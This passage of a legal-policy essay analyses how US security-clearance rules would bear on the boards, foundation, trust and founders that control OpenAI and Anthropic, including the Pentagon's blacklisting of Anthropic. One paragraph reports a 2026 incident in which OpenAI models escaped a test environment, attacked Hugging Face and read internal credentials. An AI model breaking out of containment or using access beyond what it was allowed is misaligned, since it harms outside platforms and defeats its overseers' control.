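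Trump used the same method more widely against law firms. In early 2025, he issued orders against several large firms that had represented his opponents or employed lawyers who had investigated him. The orders typically directed agencies to suspend the clearances of the firms' staff, restrict their entry to federal buildings and examine the firms' clients' government contracts. Trump withdrew the order against one firm, Paul Weiss, after it reached an agreement with him that included free legal work for causes he supported. Other firms made agreements before receiving an order.

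Perkins Coie, Jenner & Block, WilmerHale and Susman Godfrey sued instead. Four federal judges in Washington ruled for them in May and June 2025, finding the orders unconstitutional, and the government appealed. In the Perkins Coie case, Judge Beryl Howell decided that *Egan* did not prevent her from reviewing the clearance provision. Nobody had made a prediction about any particular lawyer's reliability, so the court had no expert judgment to defer to.

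That distinction helps companies challenge blanket orders, but it helps a single executive much less. If an official opened a file on one chief executive, cited foreign investments and an incomplete questionnaire, and gave written reasons, the case would look much more like Egan's. A hostile administration that had learned from the law-firm rulings would presumably proceed that way.

### Anthropic and the Defense Department

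In 2026 the Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War, declared Anthropic a supply chain risk under procurement law after the company refused to change its contract terms. This is the best-documented case of the government using security powers against an AI developer, though it did not involve anyone's clearance. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California reconstructed the events in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

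Defense and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024. DCSA had granted the company a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, so the government had presumably also cleared the officials who must hold clearances for a company to receive one. At the time, Anthropic's terms already prohibited using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. These limits were purely contractual. Anthropic could not see how the department used the models, or alter them or shut them off once they were installed.

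In the fall of 2025 the department asked Anthropic to remove all its restrictions and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept those two. On February 24, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, three days to agree. Hegseth said that if Anthropic refused, the department would designate it a supply chain risk, or it might invoke the Defense Production Act, a law for securing essential supplies, to force the company to provide Claude without the limits.

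Amodei refused publicly on February 26. The next day Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company. The formal designation followed on March 3. On March 4 Emil Michael, the official whose four-page memorandum had justified the designation, emailed Amodei a draft contract, writing, "I think we are very close here."

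Hegseth relied on two laws, and Anthropic challenged each in a different court. Section 3252 of title 10 of the US Code lets the secretary exclude a supplier from national security computer systems because of the risk that "an adversary may sabotage" or subvert them. The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 also lets the secretary exclude suppliers that pose a risk.

Judge Lin, who had temporarily blocked the government's actions in the spring, ruled on section 3252 on August 27. She found that the actions were unlawful retaliation for Anthropic's speech, that the government had denied the company a fair chance to respond beforehand, and that the company did not meet the law's definition of a risk. Several facts persuaded her that the official reasons were a pretext. The department first warned that Anthropic might disable Claude during an operation, then dropped that argument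 and warned of a sabotaged update instead. It conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings nobody fully understands. The government was also still discussing joint work with Anthropic on a newer model, Mythos. Lin rejected Anthropic's claim that the president had exceeded his constitutional powers, and she noted that the department could still choose another supplier.

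On September 25 the D.C. Circuit reached the opposite result under the 2018 law, by two votes to one. The court wrote that the department "had ample support" for finding a national security risk (quoted in Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label*, 2026). Judge Gregory Katsas wrote of the "deeply sobering prospect" that overly constrained models might shut down and make military operations fail (Reuters, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026). The majority rejected the retaliation claim, and Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented.

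These rulings are hard to reconcile. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic could or would sabotage a model. The D.C. Circuit majority was more willing to treat the restrictions themselves, and the uncertain behavior of a restricted model, as the risk. Anthropic argues in its petition for a rehearing, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), that this gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility.

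Anthropic filed that petition on October 13, and the case was still open in mid-November, according to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the full court to take the case because since 2018 it has reversed three major panel decisions that favored the executive branch. For now, the department can keep Claude out of its own supply chain under the 2018 law, but Lin's ruling blocks the wider federal ban and the order for contractors to avoid Anthropic completely.

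### What happens to the company

Nothing in Lin's account suggests that the department tried to use the clearance of Amodei or any other executive as leverage. But a similar dispute could involve clearances, because the NISPOM gives the government another way to put pressure on a cleared company's leadership.

Suppose the security officer at Larkmoor, the invented company with a Secret facility clearance, learns something damaging about the chief executive. The Code of Federal Regulations defines "adverse information" to include anything that reflects badly on a cleared employee's integrity or character. Contractors must report such information to the government, so the security officer has to report on the person who appointed them. The government may also find the problem itself, since it runs automated checks on cleared people between formal investigations. It can then suspend the chief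 executive's clearance while it decides what to do.

If a chief executive loses their clearance, the board must name someone else who holds one as the senior management official or risk losing the facility clearance. Much the same applies when the government refuses to clear a new chief executive. The former chief executive might stay on as head of research, or as an ordinary director if DCSA agreed to an exclusion, but could not keep final authority over the company's operations. The no-influence statement would make it harder to move aside a founder with enough votes to replace the board.

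A suspension could do much of this damage before anyone had proved anything. Customers might hesitate to award new contracts, and the directors would have to decide whether to wait for an appeal that could take many months. If they replaced the chief executive, a successful appeal would restore the former executive's eligibility for a clearance but not the job.

In theory, then, the government can remove the head of a cleared company without owning shares or winning a vote. How much this threatens a company depends on how much it needs classified work. SentinelOne could manage without a few clearances, and a large AI developer could close its classified business and keep its chief executive. Anthropic was more exposed in March because Hegseth's order would also have cut it off from contractors' unrelated business. The company told Judge Lin that reinstating the government's measures could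 reduce its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars.

### Should the government have this power?

A government that shares secrets has to be able to stop sharing them, because some people run into debt, form new foreign ties or start using drugs after they are cleared. A chief executive who does so can cause more damage than a technician, and it would be strange to dismiss a junior engineer for hiding foreign contacts while letting the founder carry on. Officials often have to act before any harm occurs and on intelligence that they cannot reveal in court, so they can't wait for the proof a criminal trial requires. Refusals are also rare.

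Thayer (2026) responded to Judge Lin's decision in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, written for the America First Policy Institute, a group that supports Trump's agenda. Thayer argues that the military faces real uncertainty when a supplier of essential AI reserves control over lawful uses, but accepts that a company may criticize the government or decline its business, and that national security should not end judicial review. The uncertainty is a reasonable argument for choosing a different supplier, but a weaker one for deciding who should run the existing supplier, because a disagreement about contract terms is little evidence of whether an executive will protect secrets.

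The objection to the power is that its ordinary features make it easy to abuse. Phrases such as "questionable judgment" can describe almost any controversial executive, and doubts count against the applicant. The decision-makers work for an executive branch whose president has openly ordered clearances removed from critics. Courts stopped the law-firm orders partly because the text made their political purpose clear. Lin could compare the department's explanations with one of its emails because judges reviewing an agency's decision may consider outside evidence of bad faith. An individual clearance case might end before a judge could make that comparison.

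The prospect of such a case could influence a company even if the government never brought one. A board choosing between two candidates for chief executive might prefer the one who had never criticized the administration. Executives who expected a reinvestigation might keep quiet about military uses of AI. Neither effect would leave a record for a court to review.

Congress could reduce some of the danger without giving up the power. It could guarantee an accused executive written reasons and a prompt hearing, with no exception for presidential orders, and let a judge with access to the classified file examine claims of retaliation. It could also let a cleared deputy handle the company's classified matters for a fixed period, perhaps six months, during the appeal. Suspending the executive's access would still protect the secrets immediately, and the board would not have to choose a new leader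 before the facts were settled.

Such safeguards would matter most in the protected-weights case. A developer can now refuse the government's conditions and forgo classified contracts, as Anthropic was prepared to do. If the law required clearances for the company's own models, the company could not avoid the requirement by giving up a separate line of business, and an executive who lost a clearance would lose authority over its main product.

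## OpenAI: a nonprofit foundation that appoints the company's directors

A nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, appoints the directors of OpenAI Group PBC, which develops and sells OpenAI's models. A committee of the foundation's board can also stop the company from releasing a model. DCSA would therefore have to consider the boards of both organizations, which have mostly the same members.

### The structure since October 2025

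OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit and created a for-profit subsidiary in 2019. In October 2025 it turned the subsidiary into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company that must advance a stated mission and consider the interests of people other than its shareholders. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the nonprofit foundation then held 26% of the company's equity, Microsoft held about 27%, and current and former employees and other investors held 47%.

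The foundation controls the company's board regardless of these percentages because it also holds special shares called Class N. The California Attorney General (2025) accepted the restructuring on conditions set out in an agreement with OpenAI. As long as the foundation keeps its Class N shares, its board has the "sole power and authority" to appoint the company's directors, and it can also remove them. The company needs the foundation's written approval to sell itself or its material assets, change its mission, or create most kinds of new shares that carry a vote for directors.

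Other shareholders have some power to remove directors too. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), written by a former OpenAI employee and lawyers from two advocacy groups, describes a clause in the company's certificate of incorporation that lets shareholders dismiss directors with two-thirds of the vote. Under the same clause, shareholders other than the foundation cannot remove more than a third of the board in any twelve months. At the 2025 percentages, and assuming one vote per share, they could remove a director against the foundation's wishes only with Microsoft's votes. The foundation would appoint the replacements.

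The foundation's Safety and Security Committee has more direct power over the company's work. It oversees safety and security practices in developing and deploying models, and the company had to give it "an effective approval right" over the company's actions in that area. The committee can require changes, including halting a release, even when a model meets OpenAI's own risk thresholds. When the company's directors decide safety and security questions, they must consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025).

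The committee has used this power. Its chair, Zico Kolter, testified in May 2026, during Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, that the committee had twice formally requested delays and that its questions had delayed other models. Not For Private Gain (2026) quotes this testimony in a review of OpenAI's compliance with the conditions. The group also points out that OpenAI has not published the 2024 board document defining the committee's authority, or the contract that was to create the approval right. Outsiders therefore don't know exactly what counts as a security decision. DCSA could ask to see both documents.

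A public offering could change the structure. OpenAI announced in June 2026 that it had submitted confidential draft offering documents but had not decided on timing (Wehner, 2026, *OpenAI signals potential stock market debut while weighing private-company advantages*). In September, Not For Private Gain was still asking OpenAI to confirm that the foundation's Class N powers and the committee's contractual rights would survive an offering.

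### Who sits on the two boards

OpenAI's structure page lists eight foundation directors. In July 2026, the OpenAI Foundation added two people to its own board and the company's: David Vélez, who runs the Latin American digital bank Nubank, and Robin Vince, who runs the American financial company BNY. In September, it appointed Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, to its own board and to the Safety and Security Committee. Unless anyone has left since, the foundation has eleven directors and the company nine. Kolter and Christiano attend the company's board meetings as non-voting observers.

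The table applies the rule to each of them in the whole-company case, in which OpenAI Group itself holds the facility clearance.

| Person | Foundation board | Company board | What the rule would probably require |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sam Altman | Director | Director and chief executive | Clearance, as senior management official |
| Bret Taylor | Chair | Chair | Clearance, as the company's chair |
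| Adam D'Angelo, Sue Desmond-Hellmann, Paul Nakasone, Adebayo Ogunlesi, Nicole Seligman, David Vélez, Robin Vince | Directors | Directors | Clearance or exclusion, as DCSA decides |
| Zico Kolter | Director; chairs the Safety and Security Committee | Observer | Exclusion along with the foundation, or a clearance if DCSA decides that the committee helps manage the company |
| Paul Christiano | Director; member of the same committee | Observer | The same as Kolter |

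DCSA could exclude all seven ordinary company directors, since each has one of the board's nine votes. If OpenAI wanted a committee of cleared directors like Lockheed Martin's, perhaps two or three of them would need clearances. Nakasone, a retired general who led the National Security Agency, would presumably be the easiest to clear. Vélez might be harder because of his foreign business interests. If DCSA excluded him, he would not need a clearance. Exclusion would be the only option for any director who is not a US citizen.

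Excluding these seven as company directors would not address their seats at the foundation, where they share the power to replace the company's whole board. DCSA would have to consider that power separately.

Christiano and Kolter have no vote and little influence over the company as observers, but as committee members they can help stop a release. DCSA would have to look at both roles.

The California agreement also entitles Kolter to attend every meeting of the company's board and its committees. He must receive all the information that its directors regularly receive, plus anything else they are given about AI safety and security. The agreement has no exception for classified information. If the company formed a committee of cleared directors, federal rules would keep Kolter out unless he were cleared, despite his contractual right to attend. OpenAI would then need an understanding with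 California, because neither side can end the agreement alone. Clearing Kolter would be simpler, provided he also had a need-to-know.

Christiano also advises a federal center that evaluates AI models, where he has withdrawn from all matters involving OpenAI. If he holds a clearance for that work, that clearance alone would not entitle him to see OpenAI's classified contracts. The rule on leaders would not ordinarily cover advisers who have no board seat or decision-making power, such as Dan Driscoll, the former Army secretary whom OpenAI hired in November 2026.

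### Is the foundation a parent company?

The foundation may be the company's parent, although an organization with 26% of the equity normally would not be. The eCFR's definition of a parent depends on owning a majority of the voting securities, which are those that "presently entitle" their owner to vote for directors. If the Class N shares are the only ones that carry such a vote, the foundation owns all of the voting securities and would be a parent regardless of how much equity it held.

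Appointing directors seems little different from electing them here, since the foundation's power comes from owning shares and a sole voter's choice always wins.

The California agreement gives a stronger reason to doubt that the foundation is a parent. The company needs the foundation's approval to issue new shares "entitled to vote on the election of directors", but the clause exempts some issues of Class B common stock. This suggests that Class B shares may also carry a vote for directors. If they do so now, the foundation might own only a minority of the voting securities. But that would be hard to reconcile with the foundation's sole power to appoint directors. More likely, Class B holders would get a vote only if the foundation gave up its Class N shares, in which case Class B shares do not "presently" carry one. The foundation is therefore probably a parent, though DCSA would have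 to confirm this from the certificate of incorporation.

If the foundation is a parent, the Department of Defense manual requires it to be excluded unless it has classified government work of its own. A charity that makes grants and oversees a company ordinarily would not have such work, so the foundation probably could not obtain a facility clearance just because its committee wanted to know how the military was using OpenAI's models.

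Even if the foundation is not a parent, it should go on the list of key management personnel. It can dismiss the company's directors and block a sale of the company, and its committee can stop a product, so it has more influence than any ordinary director on the list.

DCSA would probably try to exclude the foundation either way. The classification would mainly affect the procedure, because a controller that fits none of the manual's categories might have to wait for a decision from the Under Secretary's office.

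### Delegating security while overseeing it

Excluding the foundation would require the usual two resolutions. In one, the foundation's board would delegate full authority over safeguarding to the company. In the other, the company's directors, whom the foundation's board had appointed, would vouch for the arrangement.

All nine company directors also sit on the foundation's board, so nearly the same people would adopt both resolutions. That would make the resolutions easy to pass, but it would also make the separation harder to believe, because a foundation director who was no longer allowed to instruct the company on security could still raise the same point when sitting as a company director.

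Not For Private Gain warns that directors loyal mainly to the company would make the foundation's power to appoint and dismiss them meaningless. DCSA might be reassured if the foundation never used its powers, since it would then be easier to exclude. The foundation had no chief executive in September 2026 and, as far as the group could tell, no staff dedicated to overseeing the company. Taylor testified that the company is the part of OpenAI that "does AI research and ensures safety", and called the foundation a "grantmaking organization".

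But the committee has considerable powers, and they count for the no-influence statement even if they are never used. How much they matter depends on what the facility clearance covers.

#### A cleared subsidiary

If OpenAI Group put its classified work into a separate subsidiary, DCSA would normally require both OpenAI Group and the foundation to be excluded. The case for accepting this is that the committee could finish reviewing a new model before the subsidiary became involved. The company would then release the model, and the subsidiary would adapt the approved version for an agency. The subsidiary's cleared officers would protect the classified information, and the committee would not need to know what the agency did with the model.

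The committee's authority extends to all the foundation's "controlled affiliates", which would include the subsidiary, so the committee could halt a model while the subsidiary was installing it. That power would contradict the delegation of authority over classified contracts in DCSA's template for corporate parents.

OpenAI could resolve the contradiction with a narrow exception. The committee could keep its power over a model until the subsidiary committed to supplying it, and then leave decisions about that contract to the subsidiary's officers. This would probably be a material change in the committee's authority, so the foundation would have to give California's attorney general advance notice. The foundation would give up little of what it now does, so exclusion would probably work in this case.

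The drawback of the exception would be that, if the committee later discovered a dangerous flaw, it could stop the commercial version and warn the subsidiary but could not order the subsidiary to withdraw the classified version.

#### A clearance for the whole company

If OpenAI Group held the facility clearance itself, the foundation could argue that its committee deals with the security of model development and deployment, which is separate from the protection of classified information under the NISPOM. The foundation could delegate every decision about classified networks, documents and staff without giving up any power that the committee is known to have used. Its power to appoint directors should not prevent its exclusion either, since ordinary parent companies have the same power.

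Unlike an ordinary parent, the committee can stop a release itself, without working through the directors. If OpenAI had promised a new model to an intelligence agency by a certain date, a two-month delay would directly affect the performance of a classified contract. Kolter's testimony suggests that this is more than a remote possibility.

The approval right might also conflict with Altman's duties. *As Anthropic Goes Public, Who Has the Power to Stop an AI* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that under OpenAI's internal rules, the chief executive or a designee makes the final decision on whether a model is safe enough to release. The committee can overrule that decision. Altman could still qualify as senior management official, since every chief executive answers to someone. But the regulation requires that official to have authority to direct all measures needed to safeguard classified information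 at the facility. If the committee could veto one of those measures, Altman would not fully have that authority. The contract between the foundation and the company would need to exempt those measures from the veto.

Even with that exception, the company's board could not comfortably sign the no-influence statement as long as the committee could halt models promised under classified contracts. The foundation could give up that power, as in the subsidiary case, but it would lose more here because the company serves commercial and classified customers with much the same models.

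Clearing the committee's members would be a better solution. DCSA could justify this under the manual's rule on people "exercising management authorities", since the committee can stop the company's main product. The foundation as an organization would remain excluded and would leave safety decisions about classified work to the cleared committee. The manual has no template for dividing a parent, so DCSA would have to agree to a special arrangement.

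This would preserve the committee's power but give the government influence over its membership. If the government refused to clear Kolter or Christiano, the foundation would have to find someone else for the classified part of the job, and it might come to prefer candidates officials would readily approve. That would be awkward, because the committee's decisions might frustrate the same officials' plans.

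The attorneys general could object to either solution. The foundation's directors have a legal duty to its mission, and they accepted the committee's powers as a condition of the restructuring. California or Delaware might sue them if they gave up too much oversight to satisfy DCSA, but the company might not get its clearance if they kept too much.

#### Protected weights

In the protected-weights case, the best argument for signing the no-influence statement is that the committee's main power can only make the weights safer from theft. The committee can forbid a release or demand further precautions, but the California agreement doesn't let it order the company to publish a model. Keeping a model unreleased also limits how many people and machines handle it. If Congress aimed the law only at theft, such a veto would do no harm.

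The foundation has other powers that could affect the security of the model weights or who has access to them. Its committee's right to approve security actions might let it delay a measure that the company's security staff wanted. Its board must consent to a sale of the company, which would include the weights. The company must also give the foundation the access to models, research and employees that it reasonably needs for its mission, and if they disagree about what is reasonable, the foundation's board decides. The agreement requires arrangements that preserve the value of the intellectual property, so access might mean using a model without being able to copy it. But a board could hardly promise that the foundation would have no access to the weights while the foundation could decide what access was reasonable.

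An incident in the summer of 2026 shows how much the committee might need to know. On July 21, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. About 700 AI agents took part in the attack, according to Not For Private Gain. Agents also gained administrator access to OpenAI's internal systems and read hundreds of stored credentials. OpenAI announced that the committee would oversee its investigation.

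To do that properly, the committee's members would have to learn exactly how the company's defenses had failed. A law protecting the weights would probably restrict that information, because a foreign intelligence service could use it to steal the weights. An excluded committee would receive a summary of one of the most serious security failures in the company's history and would be unable to check it.

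Exclusion would therefore work poorly here, and the committee's members would need clearances. A majority of the foundation's directors would probably need them too, because they can change the committee's membership and replace the company's board. The foundation's board has eleven members, so at least six would need clearances. Altman and Taylor would already have theirs, which leaves at least four more. The foundation could keep its powers only as long as it could find enough directors whom the government would accept.

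### The dismissal of Sam Altman in November 2023

OpenAI's best-known governance crisis shows how the rule would work when leaders change suddenly. At the time, the nonprofit's board governed the business directly. The board's six directors included Altman, the chief executive, and Greg Brockman, the chair. Suppose that OpenAI had held a Secret facility clearance under today's rules, that Altman and Brockman had been cleared, and that DCSA had allowed the board to exclude the other four.

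| Date | What happened | What the rule would have required |
|---|---|---|
| November 17 | The board dismissed Altman and removed Brockman as chair. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, became interim chief executive. | A clearance for Murati, or her temporary exclusion with a cleared employee standing in; a cleared chair, or clearances for most of the directors |
| November 19 | Emmett Shear, an outsider who had run the streaming company Twitch, replaced Murati. | The temporary exclusion of Shear, unless he was already cleared, and a cleared employee standing in |
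| November 21 | OpenAI announced that Altman would return, with a new board chaired by Bret Taylor. | Confirmation that Altman was still eligible; a clearance for Taylor |

The first change would have caused the most trouble. If Murati had already held a clearance as a senior technical officer, she could have become senior management official at once. But the board had also removed its chair, and DCSA's practice for boards without a chair would have required clearances for three of the remaining four directors. All four were excluded in this example, so the board would have had to appoint a cleared chair quickly or ask DCSA for time.

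The removals would also have cast doubt on the exclusion resolutions. The board had affirmed that none of the four directors held a position from which they could harm classified work, yet together they had just removed the only two cleared directors. Each affirmation might still have been defensible, because no single director could have removed them alone. Even so, DCSA would have had good reason to ask what the four planned to do next.

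During Shear's temporary exclusion, Murati could have handled his security responsibilities if she had a clearance and stayed with the company. Shear was replaced after about two days, long before any clearance investigation could have finished.

Many employees were threatening to resign. If the facility security officer or the insider threat official had left, the company would have needed a cleared replacement immediately.

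Altman would already have been through an investigation, but his return could still have been difficult. The board had publicly said it dismissed him because he was not "consistently candid" with it. The security officer would probably have had to report this as adverse information on November 17, and would have been working for Altman again a few days later. According to Stokel-Walker, an independent review eventually attributed the dismissal to a breakdown in trust and not to concerns about AI safety. The government could have suspended his clearance while it waited for such an explanation.

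DCSA has no deadline and probably would not have acted against the company's clearance within five days. The rule could still have affected the negotiations. Hiring any outside candidate would have meant months of uncertainty about a clearance, while Altman could have resumed the job immediately unless the government suspended him. Directors trying to keep classified customers would have had one more reason to rehire him.

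## Anthropic: a trust that elects most directors and founders who hold most votes

OpenAI has one controller, its foundation, while Anthropic has two. The trustees of its Long-Term Benefit Trust choose most of the directors, and a company owned by seven of Anthropic's founders casts most of the votes on nearly everything else that shareholders decide. The rule on leaders is hard to apply to either the trust or the founders' company.

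DCSA presumably decided how to treat the trust before it granted Anthropic a facility clearance, but it does not normally publish such decisions. The founders' voting company did not yet exist when the clearance was granted. A cleared company has to report changes in who controls it, so DCSA may have had to review Anthropic's ownership and control again when the company sold shares to the public in November 2026.

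### Five classes of shares

Anthropic became a publicly traded company on November 19, as Stokel-Walker reported. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed in October to register the sale of its shares, divides the company's stock into five classes.

| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Economic rights |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, the founders and other investors | One per share, but never more than 49.9% of the general vote in total | Yes |
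| N | Mainly business partners, including Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires | Yes |
| T (one share) | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes a majority of directors | No |
| F (one share) | Founder LLC, the founders' company | 50.1% of the general vote, including elections for the other directors | No |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Certain limited matters | No |

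The founders' voting power depends little on how much of the company they own. According to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, the seven founders each hold about 240 million Class A shares, which together make up roughly a tenth of the company. Issuing more stock cannot dilute the Class F vote, and a founder could give away 98% of their shares and still help decide how to cast it.

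Founder LLC's members are Dario Amodei, the chief executive; Daniela Amodei, the president; Tom Brown; Jack Clark; Jared Kaplan; Sam McCandlish; and Christopher Olah. They decide by majority, and *Anthropic IPO Live* (Wise, 2026) points out that any four of them therefore control the Class F vote. If no majority agrees, the vote follows the split among Class A shares. The Class F share lapses if the LLC has fewer than three of these seven members for 90 days.

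This would make it easier for DCSA to deal with foreign shareholders. Class A investors cannot outvote the founders, so a foreign investor could not elect a director without the founders' support, except perhaps when the founders were deadlocked.

The employees' Class E shares may matter more than their limited votes suggest. In September, Business Standard's *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026) described them as tie-breakers on some corporate issues. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) reports that employees lose the shares if they go to work for a rival.

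Critics had long suspected that someone could override the trust. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, an essay from the website AI Lab Watch, criticized Anthropic for not publishing the terms on which stockholders could apparently overrule or abolish it. In *Anthropic's corporate structure*, loops (2026), a user of the forum LessWrong, found no such power in the charter that applied before the offering and guessed that it was in the trust agreement, which was still secret. Anthropic has since filed that agreement publicly. The override would not be easy to use, because changes to the structure need substantial agreement from several groups. Still, it gives the founders some indirect authority over the trust's seats as well as their own. No single employee would have enough influence to be listed among the key management personnel.

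### The board and the trustees

The trust fills four of the board's seven seats. In October 2026 three of the trust's directors were serving: Reed Hastings, the co-founder of Netflix and lead independent director; Chris Liddell, a former official in Trump's White House; and Vas Narasimhan, who runs the Swiss drug company Novartis. The trust's fourth seat had been vacant since Jay Kreps resigned in May. The other three directors were Dario Amodei; Daniela Amodei, who chairs the board; and Yasmin Razavi, whom holders of preferred shares elected before the offering. Founder LLC now has the deciding vote on those three seats.

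A vacancy can change who controls the board. Under the earlier charter, the chief executive broke ties, so with one trust seat empty, Dario Amodei could have won a vote that split three to three between the trust's directors and the others. If a clearance requirement delayed the trust's appointments, it could unintentionally shift power to management.

One of the seats that make up the trust's majority needs additional approval, according to Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question*. If that approval must come from outside the trust, the trustees can fill only three of the seven board seats on their own.

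The trust itself has five seats. Its four trustees in late October were:

- Neil "Buddy" Shah, the chair, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative
- Richard Fontaine, who runs the Center for a New American Security, a think tank
- Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the Federal Reserve
- Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist

Anthropic explains that existing trustees select new ones in consultation with the company. The founders helped choose the first group, however. Trustees serve one-year terms, so they can presumably remove a colleague by not reelecting them.

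Trustees own no Anthropic stock and are supposed to be independent of management, but the separation is incomplete. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar left the trust in August to become Anthropic's chief global affairs officer (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*).

### Which leaders would need clearances

The table applies the rule in the whole-company case.

| Person or group | Role | What the rule would probably require |
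|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei | Chief executive and director | Clearance, as senior management official |
| Daniela Amodei | President and chair | Clearance, as chair |
| Reed Hastings, Chris Liddell, Vas Narasimhan and a fourth director | Directors elected by the trust | Clearance or exclusion, as DCSA decides |
| Yasmin Razavi | Director | Clearance or exclusion, as DCSA decides |
| The trust and its trustees | Elect and remove four directors | Exclusion, unless DCSA finds that trustees help manage the company |
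| Founder LLC | Casts 50.1% of the general vote | Exclusion of the LLC, perhaps with clearances for some members |

The only two directors who would certainly need clearances are the Amodeis, who are siblings and founders. DCSA could let the board exclude every director the trust elected from access to classified information. Those directors would then hold a majority of the board votes but would depend on the Amodeis for any account of the classified work. This would weaken the trust's check on management, which is part of the reason it exists.

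Anthropic could avoid this by getting clearances for two or three of the trust's directors and forming a committee like Lockheed Martin's. Liddell probably held a clearance at the White House. Narasimhan might have more difficulty getting one, because he runs a foreign company and investigators examine such business interests closely. According to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, those two were the only members of the board's safety and risk committee in October. If the government cleared only Liddell, he would have to do all of the committee's classified work alone.

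Another solution would be to make one of the trust's directors the chair. DCSA would then have to clear that director, and Daniela Amodei could remain president.

### Is either controller a parent company?

The NISPOM's majority test for a parent assumes that whoever has the most votes chooses the board, which isn't true at Anthropic.

The trust owns a single share and has no vote on general matters, but it elects four of the seven directors. Founder LLC has a majority of the general vote but controls only three seats. If DCSA identified the parent by general votes, it would choose Founder LLC and overlook the trust. If it went by shares owned, neither would qualify as the parent.

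DCSA would not have to settle the question, because it can also require the exclusion of organizations that are not parents. The simplest approach would be to treat both as parents. Each would exclude itself and delegate to Anthropic full authority over safeguarding classified information.

The Amodeis would then be cleared as officers of Anthropic while belonging to an excluded company, Founder LLC. They could know about a classified contract but couldn't discuss its secrets with the LLC's other members when deciding how to vote.

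The other five members could also cast the Class F vote without the Amodeis, since any four are enough. If DCSA wanted every possible majority to include someone with a clearance, it would have to clear four of the seven, that is, two besides the Amodeis. All four would have to be US citizens.

The board could make the no-influence statement about Founder LLC more easily than about an ordinary parent, which can elect every director. The statement might be harder to make about the LLC's individual members. A founder who also directs Anthropic's research could harm a classified contract by moving the contract's best engineers to other work, without using the Class F vote. DCSA would have to consider each founder's job as well as their membership of the LLC.

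### How much influence the trustees have

The trustees clearly have indirect authority over management, because they elect most of the directors, who choose the chief executive. The trust should therefore be on the list of key management personnel, even if it is debatable whether trustees are "officials" of a company that does not employ them.

That doesn't mean the trustees need clearances. DCSA already lets directors make the no-influence statement about a parent company that can remove them, and a single trustee, with one vote in five, has much less power than such a parent.

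The registration statement also helps the board because it denies the trust any authority over daily management or strategy, according to *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026). If that description is complete, the trustees could delegate every decision about classified information without giving up any authority. But *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (Bilanz, 2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal article, had said a few days earlier that the trust could block important decisions.

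Some of the trust's powers go beyond elections. Trustees advise Anthropic's leaders on major decisions, and their power to replace most of the board makes that advice harder to ignore. The Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) explained that the trust was also entitled to advance notice of board actions that could materially affect the business. According to loops, these actions included the transfer of a sufficiently capable model. If Anthropic planned to transfer such a model to an intelligence agency, the notice might contain classified information. The company would have to leave out the details, and the trustees might be unable to tell whether they should object.

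Of the trust's roles, the one most likely to conflict with the no-influence statement is in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for managing dangerous AI capabilities. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer ordinarily decide whether the company has assessed a model's risks well enough to proceed. But as Sharma explains, the board and the trust must both approve the company's Risk Report if the case for proceeding relies heavily on the argument that Anthropic's model adds relatively little to the risks that other companies' models already pose. By withholding approval, the trustees could delay a model that Anthropic had promised to the military.

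This power is narrower than that of OpenAI's safety committee because it covers only one kind of argument. It also comes from a policy Anthropic wrote for itself, not from an agreement with a state. Anthropic could exempt model versions built for classified contracts, or wait for the trust's approval before promising a model to an agency. If it did either, the board could probably sign the no-influence statement.

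The trust could make such a concession with less risk of a lawsuit than OpenAI's foundation would face. Under the filed trust agreement, the voting trustees, Anthropic and Founder LLC can all enforce its terms. Other investors can do so only if they have held at least 10% of the relevant voting power for a year and keep it throughout the lawsuit. So almost no one could challenge a concession under the agreement except the people who had negotiated it with DCSA.

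The trustees will become more powerful as founders leave. Mowshowitz expects the trust to run the company once the Class F share lapses. The other directors would then depend on ordinary shareholders, and board terms would last three years. DCSA might then be less willing to exclude the trustees, even if their formal powers had not changed.

### A different kind of voting trust

Some foreign-owned contractors have used voting trusts, in which government-approved trustees with clearances hold the owner's shares and vote them. At first glance, Anthropic's trustees are similar, since they too are a few people with no financial stake in the company who stand between its investors and its board.

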